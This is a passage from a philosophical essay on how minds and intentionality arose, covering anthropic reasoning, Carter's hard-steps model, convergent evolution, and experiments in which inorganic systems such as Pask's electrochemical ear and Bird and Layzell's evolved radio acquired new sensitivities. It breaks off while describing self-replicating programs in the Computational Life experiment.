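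Ginsburg and Jablonka start from a list of features that, taken together, they think most researchers would accept as enough for minimal consciousness. The list includes intentionality, along with combining information from different senses, attending to some things over others, holding information over time, valuing things as good or bad, and distinguishing oneself from the world. They argue that unlimited associative learning requires all these features to work together, so an animal that learns this way is probably conscious. They do not claim that this learning is itself consciousness, or that animals without it feel nothing.

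Critics mainly object that the argument infers what a system feels from what it can do. Computer programs can already learn about combinations, chains and delays, and can change the value they give to an outcome, yet few people think this alone makes them conscious.

Experiments on people have not settled whether learning to link two events separated by a gap in time requires consciousness. In 1998, Robert Clark and Larry Squire played people a tone and then blew a puff of air at their eyes. When there was a gap between the two, only people who noticed that the tone predicted the puff learned to blink at the tone. But in 2009, Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues found that some patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state could learn across a similar gap. Either this learning does not require consciousness or these patients were conscious to some degree despite their diagnosis.

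Unlimited associative learning seems to be better evidence of flexible content than of experience. In an experiment reported in 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar, then made some of them ill after they ate sugar away from the lever. Those rats then pressed less, even though pressing had never made them ill. A fixed link between seeing the lever and pressing it cannot explain this. The rats seem to have learned that pressing produced sugar, and to have used that knowledge when sugar lost its appeal. Jonathan Bennett found this flexibility missing in Dennett's vending machine.

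### What the method cannot recover

Fossils and genomes help date bodies, genes and sometimes behaviour, but unevenly. Soft animals rarely fossilise, and a group becomes recognisable in the fossil record only some time after it has split from its relatives. An organism can have a gene for a synaptic protein without having synapses, and we cannot tell what an animal could learn just from knowing that it had neurons.

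Comparisons with living species have a different weakness, because no living comb jelly, jellyfish, flatworm or *Stentor* is our ancestor. Jokura and Jékely criticise arranging living animals on a ladder with simple nerve nets at the bottom. Some marine worms, for example, probably have more diffuse nervous systems than their ancestors did. A simple living animal may therefore have lost abilities its ancestors had, or gained abilities they lacked.

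Fossils don't preserve the content of an animal's inner states. Experimenters can give living bacteria and frogs misleading signals, but they can't do that with the extinct *Ikaria*. Its trail might show that it moved towards food, but the trail would be the same whether its inner state meant "food", meant only "this chemical is getting stronger", or had no content.

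## What a single evolutionary history can and cannot prove

People draw three conclusions from the fact that natural selection produced animals with minds. The most modest is that intentionality can arise without anyone planning it. A stronger one is that it is likely to arise wherever conditions suit it, and the strongest is that this is true even in other materials, such as metal or silicon.

A single case is enough to show that something is possible. Intentionality evolved in living things on Earth, so it can arise spontaneously. But we can't tell how likely that was unless we know how often life has evolved and not produced it, and we know even less about its chances of arising in an inorganic system.

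If intentionality arose on Earth without a designer, as Butler's argument assumes, then unplanned intentionality is possible. This doesn't show that it was likely, because Earth is only one planet. It also doesn't show that the same could happen in other materials, because every creature in Earth's evolutionary history is made of cells.

### Why our own minds are weak evidence

The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have argued that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers can probably produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, reply that this argument assumes intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. Even if only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life ever produced intelligence, they note, everyone who wondered about the matter would still live on a planet where it had evolved.

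An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because we can make an observation only under certain conditions. The physicist Brandon Carter illustrates it in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983) with a barn that is losing wheat to either mice or rats. The first animal caught in the trap is a mouse, but this isn't evidence for mice over rats, because the trap is too small to catch a rat. Carter says that the existence of life on Earth likewise has "no discriminating power" between the view that life is common on habitable planets and the view that it is rare.

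Shulman and Bostrom write about human-level intelligence, but their point also applies to intentionality. Anyone who asks how minds arose must already have thoughts about minds, so observers will find that intentionality arose in their own ancestry however improbable that was.

### One planet in ten, or one in a billion

Suppose that minds able to ask this question arise either on one suitable planet in ten or on one in a billion, and that we initially consider these two possibilities equally likely. Suppose also that there are a trillion suitable planets, and that every planet with such minds has the same number of observers. Such minds would then exist on 100 billion planets if they are common and on 1,000 if they are rare.

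According to the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers. On either hypothesis, every observer lives on a planet where minds arose, so finding minds here is certain and the odds stay even.

According to the self-indication assumption, a person's own existence favours hypotheses on which there are more observers. We should then multiply the odds by the number of observers, which makes the common hypothesis 100 million times as probable as the rare one. The argument is that evidence favours the hypothesis that makes it more likely, and any particular person is more likely to exist if there are more people.

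The self-indication assumption seems to settle a biological question without biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that, even if all the other evidence favoured their one-in-10<sup>1000</sup> hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepted the assumption should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hypothesis was false. Philosophers call this the presumptuous philosopher problem.

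Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a way to avoid it. They imagine a reasoner called Alice in a universe with *M* observers. The chance that one of them has exactly Alice's memories is proportional to *M*. But the chance that Alice, rather than one of the others, is the observer whose evidence we are examining is 1/*M*. When we multiply the two, *M* cancels out, so Alice learns only that the number of observers isn't zero. If minds arise with probability *p* on each of *N* planets, the chance that they arise at least once is

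1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

This makes the number of planets important:

| Suitable planets | Chance of any minds if they arise on 1 in 10 | Chance of any minds if they arise on 1 in a billion | Odds in favour of the common hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Nearly 100% | 0.1% | 1,000 to 1 |
| 1 billion | Nearly 100% | 63% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1 trillion | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Even |

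If the universe has well over a billion suitable planets, we can learn almost nothing from our existence about which hypothesis is true. This seems the most reasonable answer, although philosophers still dispute the self-indication assumption.

Features that observers don't need are more informative. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, bats' ability to find their way by echoes. Suppose it evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers like us. If the figure were 1%, we would probably live on a planet without it, so finding it here favours the 100% hypothesis by 100 to 1. To learn how hard minds are to evolve, we similarly need evidence that observers were not bound to find.

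### Carter's hard steps

Timing is one source of such evidence. Carter noticed that intelligent observers took about half the Sun's lifetime to appear. He saw no reason why biological evolution and the burning of a star should take similar lengths of time. If observers usually evolved much faster, we would probably have appeared when the Earth was much younger. Carter concluded that they usually take far longer than any star allows. In the few places where they do evolve in time, they tend to appear late.

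Carter explained the delay by supposing that evolution requires several "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than the time available. If there are *n* such steps and all happen within the available time *T*, the chance that they are complete by time *t* is about (*t*/*T*)<sup>*n*</sup>. He assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burns steadily, about 10 billion years. More recent estimates suggest that life has only about another billion years, so roughly 80% of the available time has passed.

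| Number of hard steps | Chance of finishing as early as we did if 45% of the time has gone | Chance if 80% of the time has gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 64% |
| 3 | 9% | 51% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 21% |

Carter therefore thought there were only one or two hard steps. The newer estimates allow for several more, but not hundreds.

We cannot tell from the timing how hard each evolutionary step was. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, imagines people who have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to pick, but we hear only from people who finish. In one successful attempt, the three hardest locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. Even a lock that usually took a million years would take about as long in the rare successful attempts.

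A similar problem affects the evidence that life began early. If observers always take about four billion years to evolve from the first cells, they will exist only where life started early. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) allows for this and still finds that the evidence favours a fast start. If the first sign of life appears after a time *t*<sub>L</sub> on a planet whose biosphere lasts for a time *T*, the odds in favour of a fast start are at least *T*/(2*t*<sub>L</sub>), provided there is enough time left for observers to evolve. Suppose the oceans formed 4.4 billion years ago, the common ancestor of all living cells lived 4.2 billion years ago, and life has another billion years to go. The odds are then at least 5.4/0.4, or about 13 to 1. Brewer and colleagues conclude, however, that an early start does not rule out life being very rare.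 Neither result shows how often life leads to minds.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) argue in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there may be no hard steps. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have arisen only once, which people usually take as a sign that it was improbable. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations. The first organisms to make a breakthrough may have filled the available niches and prevented others from repeating it, or the same breakthrough may have occurred at other times without leaving a trace.

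The amoeba *Paulinella* shows how evidence that an evolutionary event happened more than once could be lost. Its ancestor acquired a photosynthetic bacterium about 100 million years ago. The ancestor of algae and plants had done the same more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Scientists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than half a million species of land plants. If these amoebae had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly never have discovered that the event happened twice.

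Mills and colleagues also offer a reason why humans arrived late. People need at least 53 to 59% of the present level of oxygen to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably contained that much for only about the last 9% of Earth's history. The planet's slow chemistry would then explain the delay, rather than a run of improbable biological events. This is a serious challenge to Carter, who couldn't think of a good reason for such a delay. But it might only move the improbability from biology to geology, because nobody knows how often planets build up this much oxygen. Mills and colleagues suggest testing the hard-steps model by looking for signs of oxygen and technology on other planets, and do not claim to have refuted it.

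Even if Carter is right, intentionality need not be one of the hard steps. His examples were the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". If those were the only hard steps, simple intentionality might exist almost everywhere life does, while beings able to philosophise about it would be rare.

### Minds that evolved more than once

Repeated origins on Earth are better evidence than our own existence, which required only one lineage to evolve intelligence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses and mammals evolved complicated brains separately, and both can remember, solve problems and use tools. The ancestors of birds and mammals separated about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

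Suppose each lineage starting from that worm had only a one-in-a-million chance of evolving such abilities. We would still find them in our own lineage, but the chance of finding them in at least one of thirty others would be about 30 in a million. Shulman and Bostrom reasonably conclude that the path from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals was probably not extremely hard.

However, these lineages all inherited the same starting materials. Eyes evolved many times, but they all use proteins called opsins, and the animals that have them share control genes such as *PAX6*, which their common ancestor already had. That ancestor may also have had some obscure and very improbable feature that made good brains easy to evolve. Octopuses and crows would then both have benefited from the same lucky event, so they would not be independent evidence about how likely it was. The same applies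 to neurons, unless comb jellies evolved theirs separately.

Human-level intelligence appears only once, but this is weak evidence that it is hard to evolve. Humans occupy the niche of the dominant tool-user and may have helped drive their closest rivals, such as the Neanderthals, to extinction.

How many times simple intentionality has arisen depends on what creates content. On Papineau's account, a new content arises whenever selection favours a response because of some condition in the world. Vervet alarm calls and the bacterial response to warmth would then be separate cases, among countless others. If so, simple content arises easily once organisms are reproducing and competing, and any very unlikely step must have come earlier, in the origin of life. On a theory that ties content to consciousness, these cases would count only if the organisms were conscious. On either view, the cases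 don't show how easily content could arise in something that was never alive, because all the organisms share an ancestor.

### Small steps and vague boundaries

Three claims about the origin of minds need to be kept separate: that there was no sharp first mind, that our earliest ancestors had a little mind, and that having a mind is a matter of degree. The argument that minds must fade gradually as we look back through our ancestors, because complicated traits evolve gradually, conflates these claims.

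Because evolution proceeds in small steps, we have good reason to doubt that any one organism was clearly the first with a mind. It would be odd for an organism with intentional states to have an almost identical parent with none. This isn't conclusive, because a gradual change can have a sudden effect, as when steadily cooling water freezes. Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, allows for something like this in biology but prefers to make sense of a gradual origin.

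The other two claims don't follow. Latin turned into French so gradually that no child spoke French to parents who spoke only Latin, but Julius Caesar still spoke no French at all. The boundary between the languages was vague, so the question "Is this French?" had no definite answer for some speakers in between, but this doesn't mean that everyone on the Latin side spoke a little French.

Height comes in degrees, but Godfrey-Smith points out that accepting this doesn't make more people tall. Similarly, a gradual origin of experience does not imply that bacteria are slightly conscious. Experience might have developed gradually and still be recent, if it depends on something like working memory.

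Intentionality could also have a vague boundary because functions can emerge gradually. When a mutation first makes a bacterium prepare for low oxygen in response to warmth, the response is useful only by accident. After selection has favoured the response for thousands of generations, it has a function, but there is probably no exact generation at which it acquired one. A signal's meaning may become more definite as selection continues, but this doesn't mean that the early signals were slightly true or slightly false.

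Evolution can also have real stages with vague boundaries. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) asks whether some especially important inventions came in a natural order, even though evolution branches and is mostly gradual. For example, the invention of learning could mark an important stage even if nobody could say which animal learned first.

### Three accounts of the same record

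The evolutionary record is compatible with very different views about when minds began:

| View | When minds, or their mental ingredients, began | What later evolution did |
|---|---|---|
| Late emergence | With brains, or with some later ability | Produced the first minds |
| Mind in every cell | With the first cells | Made simple minds more complicated |
| Mind in all matter | They were always there | Arranged mental ingredients into organisms |

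People who hold these views disagree about which of these organisms had minds, though they can agree on the date of every fossil, the function of every gene and what each animal could do. Fossil bones and burrows cannot settle this disagreement.

de Weerd and Dung (2025), in *How to Live in the Moment*, warn against a circular argument that is easy to make here. Suppose a theory says that consciousness requires a certain kind of brain, and that such brains first appear in the Cambrian. A supporter might infer that consciousness began in the Cambrian, and then treat the agreement between the theory and this date as evidence for the theory. But the date came from the theory. de Weerd and Dung accept that independent evidence about when consciousness arose could count for or against a theory. They argue, however, that the main evidence has to come from humans and other animals alive today.

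The philosopher Walter Veit thinks that consciousness evolved to help animals make difficult trade-offs, such as between finding food and avoiding danger. He argues that these trade-offs became much harder during the Cambrian, as animals gained more ways to act, and that feelings of good and bad gave them a common scale for comparing their options. The evolutionary record may support the claim that animals faced harder choices, but it doesn't show that they used feelings to make them.

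People who all accept a gradual history still have the same disagreement. According to what Godfrey-Smith calls the transformation view, later kinds of thinking changed a simpler form of experience that already existed. Lakhany (2025), in *Evolution & Experience*, argues against him for the latecomer view that experience itself came late.

These writers are discussing consciousness, but intentionality raises a similar difficulty. Papineau's theory implies that content first appeared in very simple organisms, whereas Burge's implies that representation first appeared in animals with more sophisticated perception. We have to choose between the theories before we can use fossils to date the origin of intentionality.

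### What an inorganic system may lack

Carter ends by warning against assuming that a feature was essential merely because we have it. If we had been born with wings, he says, we would probably think that any advanced creature needed them. Every known mind also evolved on a planet with a large moon, but few people would say that having beliefs requires a moon. To show that a feature was necessary, we need cases in which the mind is missing because the feature is missing. Earth's history provides few such cases for the features that matter most here.

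All known minds belong to organisms that reproduce and pass on their traits. Evolution clearly needed inheritance to build brains, because useful changes can't accumulate over generations unless offspring inherit them. It doesn't follow that each new mental content requires reproduction. The box jellyfish that learned to avoid pale stripes did so within minutes, without reproducing. But it used an inherited nervous system, so the example doesn't show that a learner could arise without inheritance.

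Organisms also need to keep themselves alive. Jonas and Bickhard think this need gives a creature something to be right or wrong about. Evolutionary history cannot confirm their view, because every organism has had the need and there is no group without it for comparison. Every animal with a mind would have had it whether or not a mind requires it.

The case that minds need deep time to develop is weaker. Carter estimated that strong selection aimed steadily at producing beings like us could have done so tens of thousands of times faster. His calculation is crude, but much of the time plausibly went on changes unrelated to minds. Shulman and Bostrom add that engineers don't need to reinvent the molecules that supply cells with energy, because computers can run on electricity. They also estimate that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems in one year would take between 10<sup>31</sup>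 and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second, while the fastest computer in 2012 performed about 10<sup>16</sup>. This would be a serious obstacle for someone who had to repeat evolution in full, but it doesn't show that every route to a mind is so long.

Finally, every animal with a mind has had a body through which it could act. In early nervous systems, selection could favour a signal only if it changed what the animal did. But people who become almost completely paralysed can still think about the world, and the jellyfish's sense organs learned a new response when isolated from the rest of the body. Moving a body is therefore not always necessary for having or acquiring content, though in both examples the nervous tissue had evolved, and first developed, as part of a body that moved.

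## Laboratory experiments in which inorganic matter acquired senses

Experiments on inorganic matter offer more direct evidence about whether minds need living cells than the history of life, which cannot settle the question. In a few of these experiments, a chemical solution or a set of transistors became sensitive to sound or radio waves, although nobody had designed a part to detect them. This sensitivity may not amount to intentionality. Judging whether it does requires knowing who decided what counted as success, what kinds of structure that choice favoured, and whether any state of the system could be wrong.

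### Pask's electrochemical ear

Gordon Pask was a British pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. In 1953 he built a light show that responded to musicians through a microphone he had provided. He later wanted a machine that would develop its own ways of sensing its surroundings. Bird and Di Paolo, in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, describe what he used: a dish of ferrous sulphate (an iron salt) in solution, with several small platinum electrodes and a limited supply of current. The dish worked as follows:

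1. Current passing between electrodes deposits iron from the solution. A thread of metal grows out from the more negative electrode, along the path where the current is strongest.
2. The thread conducts much better than the solution, so later current tends to follow it and keep it intact.
3. The solution is acidic, so a thread that carries too little current dissolves.
4. Because the total current is limited, threads compete for it. Each thread puts out fine branches in many directions, and most of them dissolve.

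The network of threads has a simple kind of memory. If the experimenter sends the current through different electrodes, a new network slowly replaces the old one. If the experimenter then restores the original pattern, the old network tends to grow back, and the longer it had been there, the faster it returns. Threads also repair themselves. When Pask cut a section out of one, the gap moved along the thread until it disappeared.

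Pask trained the network by giving it more current when it did what he wanted. He explains in *The Natural History of Networks* that this reward lets the network grow but does not specify what it should build. A thread is slightly sensitive to vibration, acidity and many other disturbances. If a vibration changes the network's output in a way that brings more current, the part that responded to the vibration can grow, which makes the network more sensitive to vibration. A disturbance that brings no extra current has little lasting effect.

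Gordon Pask's friend and collaborator Stafford Beer remembered the night in 1956 or 1957 when Pask's network of threads first responded to sound. The two men hung a microphone out of a window above Baker Street in London to pick up the dawn traffic, and Pask, who was watching the dish, said, "It's growing an ear." Pask presented the work at a symposium in November 1958. At a later conference, he said the ear could distinguish a tone of about 50 Hz from one of about 100 Hz. Training took about half a day, and the network learned to tell the two tones apart more quickly once it could respond to sound at all. The ear was a gap in the threads containing fine fibres that resonated with the sound. Pask said he had made a magnetic sensor too, and Bird and Di Paolo also credit him with a network that could detect differences in acidity.

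Very little evidence of these experiments remains. Pask told the conference that he could offer nothing more detailed than "this qualitative assertion", and Beer could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the network. Glanville and Müller (2008) report in *Pask Present*, the catalogue of a Vienna exhibition, that none of Pask's own works survives to be exhibited, though the University of Vienna opened an archive of his papers in 2007. Bird and Di Paolo knew of no independent replication.

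Jon Bird and the artist Andy Webster have come closest to such an experiment. The blog Paskian Art Research (2007) describes how Bird grew metal between electrodes a fifth of a millimetre apart in copper sulphate, but it does not report training the metal to respond to anything. The two also made a video, *Tuning Pask's Ear*, which shows a growing thread beside someone tuning a wine glass. An essay in the Vienna catalogue says the video only suggests that sound might influence the thread.

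There is no reason to doubt that the threads grow and dissolve as Pask said. Axon Technologies, a company that had never heard of him, developed a computer memory in which tiny metal threads make and break connections in nanoseconds. The training is more doubtful, because any tangle of fine wires might respond differently to two tones, whether or not anyone had rewarded it. A good control would be a second network that received the same extra current at times unrelated to the sound, but Pask mentioned no such comparison when he described the ear. Beer's story also leaves it unclear how the traffic noise got from the microphone to the dish. If it arrived as an electrical signal, the microphone detected the sound, not the threads. Pask's description of resonating fibres suggests that the sound shook the threads directly, at least in the later experiments.

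If Pask's account is accurate, there is a fairly good case that the ear had a state with content. On Justin Garson's theory, the threads could acquire functions without reproducing, because some lasted by carrying current while others dissolved. If Pask gave more current when the network produced one output for 50 Hz and another for 100 Hz, then producing the second output at 50 Hz would be a mistake, and repeated mistakes would deprive the network of current that its threads needed to last. But the threads depended on correct responses only because Pask had arranged it. Beer recalled him suggesting that they make responding to sound "a survival requirement".

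### Thompson's chip

Later experimenters replaced the growing threads with electronic parts and used a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection. The program generates random circuit designs, scores them, and makes a new generation by randomly changing and combining copies of the better ones. Some researchers set up each design as a real circuit and measured what it did, whereas most engineers would test the designs in a simulation.

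Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes a 1990s experiment in which Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. He used one corner of a chip whose connections a computer can change, and selected circuits for how well they told the two signals apart. An engineer would normally use a timer, a counter, or a capacitor and resistor for this task. The evolved circuit had none of them. It had loops of connections, and the time signals took to travel through them depended on the input frequency. The cause may have been stray capacitance, the unintended storage of small amounts of charge between neighbouring parts of any circuit. Ordinary design rules would have forbidden both the loops and this way of keeping time.

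Thompson's circuit could make a mistake by giving its 10 kHz response to a 1 kHz signal. But Thompson had decided which response was correct and chosen the input that carried the signals. Although the circuit's way of telling the signals apart was unplanned, the chip did not become sensitive to anything Thompson had not connected to it.

### Bird and Layzell's evolved radio

Paul Layzell's experiment produced a new sensitivity. He built a board with about 1,500 electronic switches that a computer could set to connect components in almost any way. He plugged in ten transistors and tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. Oscillators usually get their timing from a capacitor, but he wanted to do without one.

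At first he rewarded circuits only for the frequency and strength of their oscillation. This failed, because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates and so there was nothing for selection to improve. He therefore began to reward any strong output, even if it was only noise. The score for an average frequency above 60 Hz was

*a* + *k* × (*f*<sub>min</sub> / *f*<sub>max</sub>) × (*f*<sub>target</sub> − |*f*<sub>target</sub> − *f*|),

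where *a* is the strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency over twenty samples, *f*<sub>min</sub> and *f*<sub>max</sub> are the lowest and highest frequencies among them, *f*<sub>target</sub> is 25 kHz, and *k* is a constant. A steady 25 kHz signal earns the whole of the second term. A signal that averages 25 kHz but wanders between 20 and 30 kHz earns two-thirds of it. At 60 Hz or below, the score was just *a*, so that a circuit could gain nothing extra by picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains.

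Ten of the twenty runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. But Layzell found that some other circuits that had scored well were not oscillating stably. They were apparently amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory, which were steady enough over the two milliseconds of testing to earn a good score. The formula had excluded the mains but not other outside signals.

To pick up radio waves, a circuit needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The printed circuit board's metal tracks served as the aerial, and an open switch provided the input. Many of the circuits that did not oscillate also reacted when a hand came close, which confirmed that their inputs drew very little current. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, by Bird, Layzell and colleagues, described the experiment again, but an editing error attributed the achievement to them instead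 of the circuits, and the journal had to print a correction.

### Whether the radio was a detector

Circuits that picked up the radio waves scored well and were copied, so radio reception spread by selection even though nobody had thought of it. It doesn't matter that Layzell wanted an oscillator, because ears also evolved without anyone intending them. Bird and Layzell compare the radio to a bone that helped support the gills of early fish, later propped up the jaw, and eventually became part of the ear. Perhaps a detector can develop from a failed oscillator in the same way.

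However, the experiment rewarded circuits for producing a steady signal, not for carrying information about radio waves. The waves supplied the signal that earned the score, and nothing in the experiment used a circuit's output to detect whether waves were present. The circuits used radio waves more as a leaf uses sunlight, for energy, than as a potato shoot in a dark cellar uses light, to find which way to grow.

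If someone had switched off the computers, the circuit would have stopped producing a steady signal and so failed to do what selection had favoured it for. But it would not have given a false signal, just as a heart does not give one when it stops. If there was a mistake, it was in the scoring, which counted a signal from outside as one the circuit had generated, and this was a mistake only because of what Layzell wanted to measure.

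Other circuits from the same research depended on lab equipment, but it would be odd to say they detected it, so depending on something is not enough for detecting it. One circuit stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope measuring it, because some of its current had been flowing to ground through the instrument. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

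The case against calling the radio a detector therefore seems stronger. The circuits were receivers, and they show that inorganic matter can acquire a sensitivity that nobody specified, but not that it acquired a state about radio waves. Further selection could have changed this. If Layzell had then rewarded circuits for closing a switch only when a computer was running, closing it at any other time would have been an error. Dennett's coin detector acquired a new function in Panama in a similar way.

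### Cariani's idea of epistemic autonomy

Most machines that learn have senses that their designers chose. A coin sorter that measures only diameter and colour can learn any rule that combines them, but it can't separate a steel coin from a silver one of the same size and colour. A magnetism sensor would make the task easy. Cariani (1998) makes the general point that if a machine's inputs lack the information a task requires, no amount of computing will supply it.

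Peter Cariani says that a device has a degree of epistemic autonomy if it can alter its own senses, because the device, rather than its maker, then determines what kinds of information it receives. Living things can do this. The immune system, for example, keeps producing new antibodies and makes more of those that bind well to an invader. In 1998, Cariani thought that Pask's devices were the only artefacts that had built their own new senses, though in "an extremely limited way". Bird and Layzell call the evolved radio the second such device.

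Bird and colleagues compare a machine's basic senses and movements to the letters of an alphabet. A machine that learns to respond differently to the same inputs makes new words from the letters it already has, whereas one that builds a new sensor adds a letter. Their example is the Khepera, a small research robot with eight infrared sensors, eight light sensors and two wheels. It can learn to tell objects apart, but only using the sensors it came with.

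Bird and Layzell argue that a device can develop a new sense through selection only if it meets three conditions:

- **It is in the physical world.** There it can meet influences that its designer never considered, such as radio waves from the next desk.
- **Its basic parts have no fixed jobs.** Pask's solution had no parts at all until threads grew. Transistors normally have definite jobs because engineers keep them within certain operating limits, but Layzell removed those limits.
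- **Its parts are sensitive to many kinds of influence.** A thread that only electricity could affect would never become an ear.

A system could meet these conditions for acquiring a sense without having a state that could be false. Pask decided that the network should respond to sound but didn't specify how the threads would detect it. His ear therefore had less autonomy than the radio, whose maker wasn't thinking of radio waves, but there is a stronger case that it had content, because its reward depended on the tone.

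The word "autonomy" may also be too strong. In both cases, the experimenter decided what to reward, and neither device had interests of its own that made sound or radio waves worth detecting.

### Whether a simulation can produce a new sense

Bird and Layzell also claim that simulating the evolution of a new sense is practically impossible. A programmer has to specify how each feature of the simulated world affects each sensor. To keep the program manageable, the programmer includes only the features that seem relevant. Simulated evolution can select among the connections in the program but cannot discover one that the programmer left out. If Layzell had simulated his board, he would have had no reason to include the computers next to it.

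His attempts to simulate the evolved circuits give this claim some support. A model of one of the oscillators, including all the stray capacitance he expected, did not oscillate. But a simulation of the circuit that depended on the oscilloscope worked once it included a resistor to represent the instrument. So a simulation can reproduce an unexpected connection after someone has found it, but it is hard to know in advance what to include. Bird and colleagues describe it as undecided whether pure computation could create a new basic sense.

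The argument is convincing for a closed simulation, but it applies less clearly to a program that controls real equipment. Cariani points out that a person can get new information without growing a new organ. A Geiger counter turns radiation into clicks that we can hear, and a child pokes things to find out whether they move. A program with a robot arm might similarly build itself an instrument, or push an object to learn something it could not have learned by looking.

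A system can acquire new content without a new sense. The box jellyfish that learned to avoid pale stripes used the eyes it already had. Even if no simulation can produce a new sense, a program with fixed inputs might still come to have states about the things those inputs carry information about.

### Electrical networks that learn without a processor

Physicists have since built materials that learn, in experiments much better controlled than Pask's work with threads. In 2024, Sam Dillavou and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania described a network of transistors that learns without a processor. Each transistor acts as an adjustable resistor. The network has two copies, which receive the same input voltages. The experimenters leave the output of one copy free and nudge the output of the other towards the right answer. Simple circuitry at each resistor compares the voltages across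 that resistor in the two copies and adjusts its resistance accordingly.

A small example shows why this works. Two equal resistors connect a 1-volt supply to ground, and the output, the voltage between them, is 0.5 volts. If the right answer is 0.6 volts, the experimenters nudge the output of the second copy to 0.55. In a simple version of the rule, each resistor's conductance changes in proportion to the square of its free voltage minus the square of its nudged voltage.

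| Resistor | Voltage in the free copy | Voltage in the nudged copy | Difference of squares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between supply and output | 0.50 | 0.45 | +0.0475 | Conducts better |
| Between output and ground | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.0525 | Conducts worse |

Both changes raise the output towards 0.6, although neither resistor receives information about the other. The Pennsylvania network used local adjustments like these to learn "exclusive or", a task in which the output should be high when exactly one of two inputs is high.

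The network's outputs meet the usual test for content about as well as those of Thompson's chip, because the network can give wrong answers and training has shaped its resistors to give right ones. However, the experimenters supply both the inputs and the right answers. In Cariani's terms, the network learns new responses without gaining new senses. It is most useful as evidence that learning requires neither living cells nor a program. This supports the premise that nothing essential to the origin of minds was unique to living matter.

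### Droplets that move towards fuel

Some chemical systems behave in lifelike ways without anyone rewarding them. In *The Surprisingly Lifelike Behavior Of Mindless Material*, Feehly reports on work by Richard Löffler of the University of Copenhagen and the chemist Martin Hanczyc, who study oil droplets that move on water. A reaction where the oil meets the water makes the surface tension uneven, which drives a flow along the surface that pushes the droplet. Löffler and Hanczyc found that the droplets tend to move towards conditions in which the reaction can continue.

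Löffler considers this a minimal form of goal-directed behaviour. He argues that a rock rolling downhill cannot selectively slow down or change direction, but a droplet running out of fuel "can 'detect' where more fuel is" and move there to absorb it. Feehly points out that one can also describe everything the droplet does in terms of reactions and flows, without mentioning hunger or detection. He accepts that if cognition requires a sensory apparatus and an internal representation, the droplets may only resemble cognitive systems.

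The droplet's states have no content on theories that base content on selection. Löffler and Hanczyc report that it moves towards fuel, but not that earlier droplets left more copies of themselves because they did so. The case for content is stronger on theories that base it on self-maintenance, since no experimenter has to decide that fuel is good for the droplet. But the fuel mainly maintains the droplet's movement. A droplet that runs out of fuel may stop moving and remain a droplet, whereas a bacterium that runs out of food dies. If a useless chemical changed the surface tension in the same way as fuel, it would presumably attract the droplet, much as saccharin attracts a bacterium. Moving towards that chemical would be an error only if the droplet needed the fuel for something.

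The case for intentionality would be stronger if inorganic matter could learn. Stuart Bartlett, of the California Institute of Technology, has simulated patches of reacting chemicals that learn to respond to a new substance as a sign of food. Such an association could be false, since the new substance might appear without the food. However, Bartlett designed the chemicals that store the association, so the simulation doesn't show that such chemicals would arise by themselves.

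The case for intentionality in a real droplet would be stronger if droplets also varied, divided and passed on their differences, so that those that responded well to signs of fuel came to outnumber the rest. Selection would then favour some responses over others, with no need for an experimenter to control the current as Pask did. Chemists would still have prepared the first droplets, so even this experiment would not show intentionality arising without experimenters.

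## Evolution inside computers and robots

Computer programs can vary, copy themselves and pass on their differences, and the case for droplets would be stronger if droplets did the same. The idea of evolving programs is nearly as old as the electronic computer. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Nils Aall Barricelli let numbers multiply along a row of 512 cells in a computer at Princeton in 1953. Later, when groups of numbers competed for the same place, he made them play a game called TacTix, and only the winner could reproduce. Over the generations the groups got better at the game.

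Barricelli wrote the rule by which his numbers multiplied. Some recent experimenters have left out even that.

### Programs that began to copy themselves

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes (a byte is a number from 0 to 255). Their programming language had only ten instructions, so most of the bytes did nothing. Each round, or epoch, went as follows:

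1. The computer paired the programs at random and joined each pair end to end.
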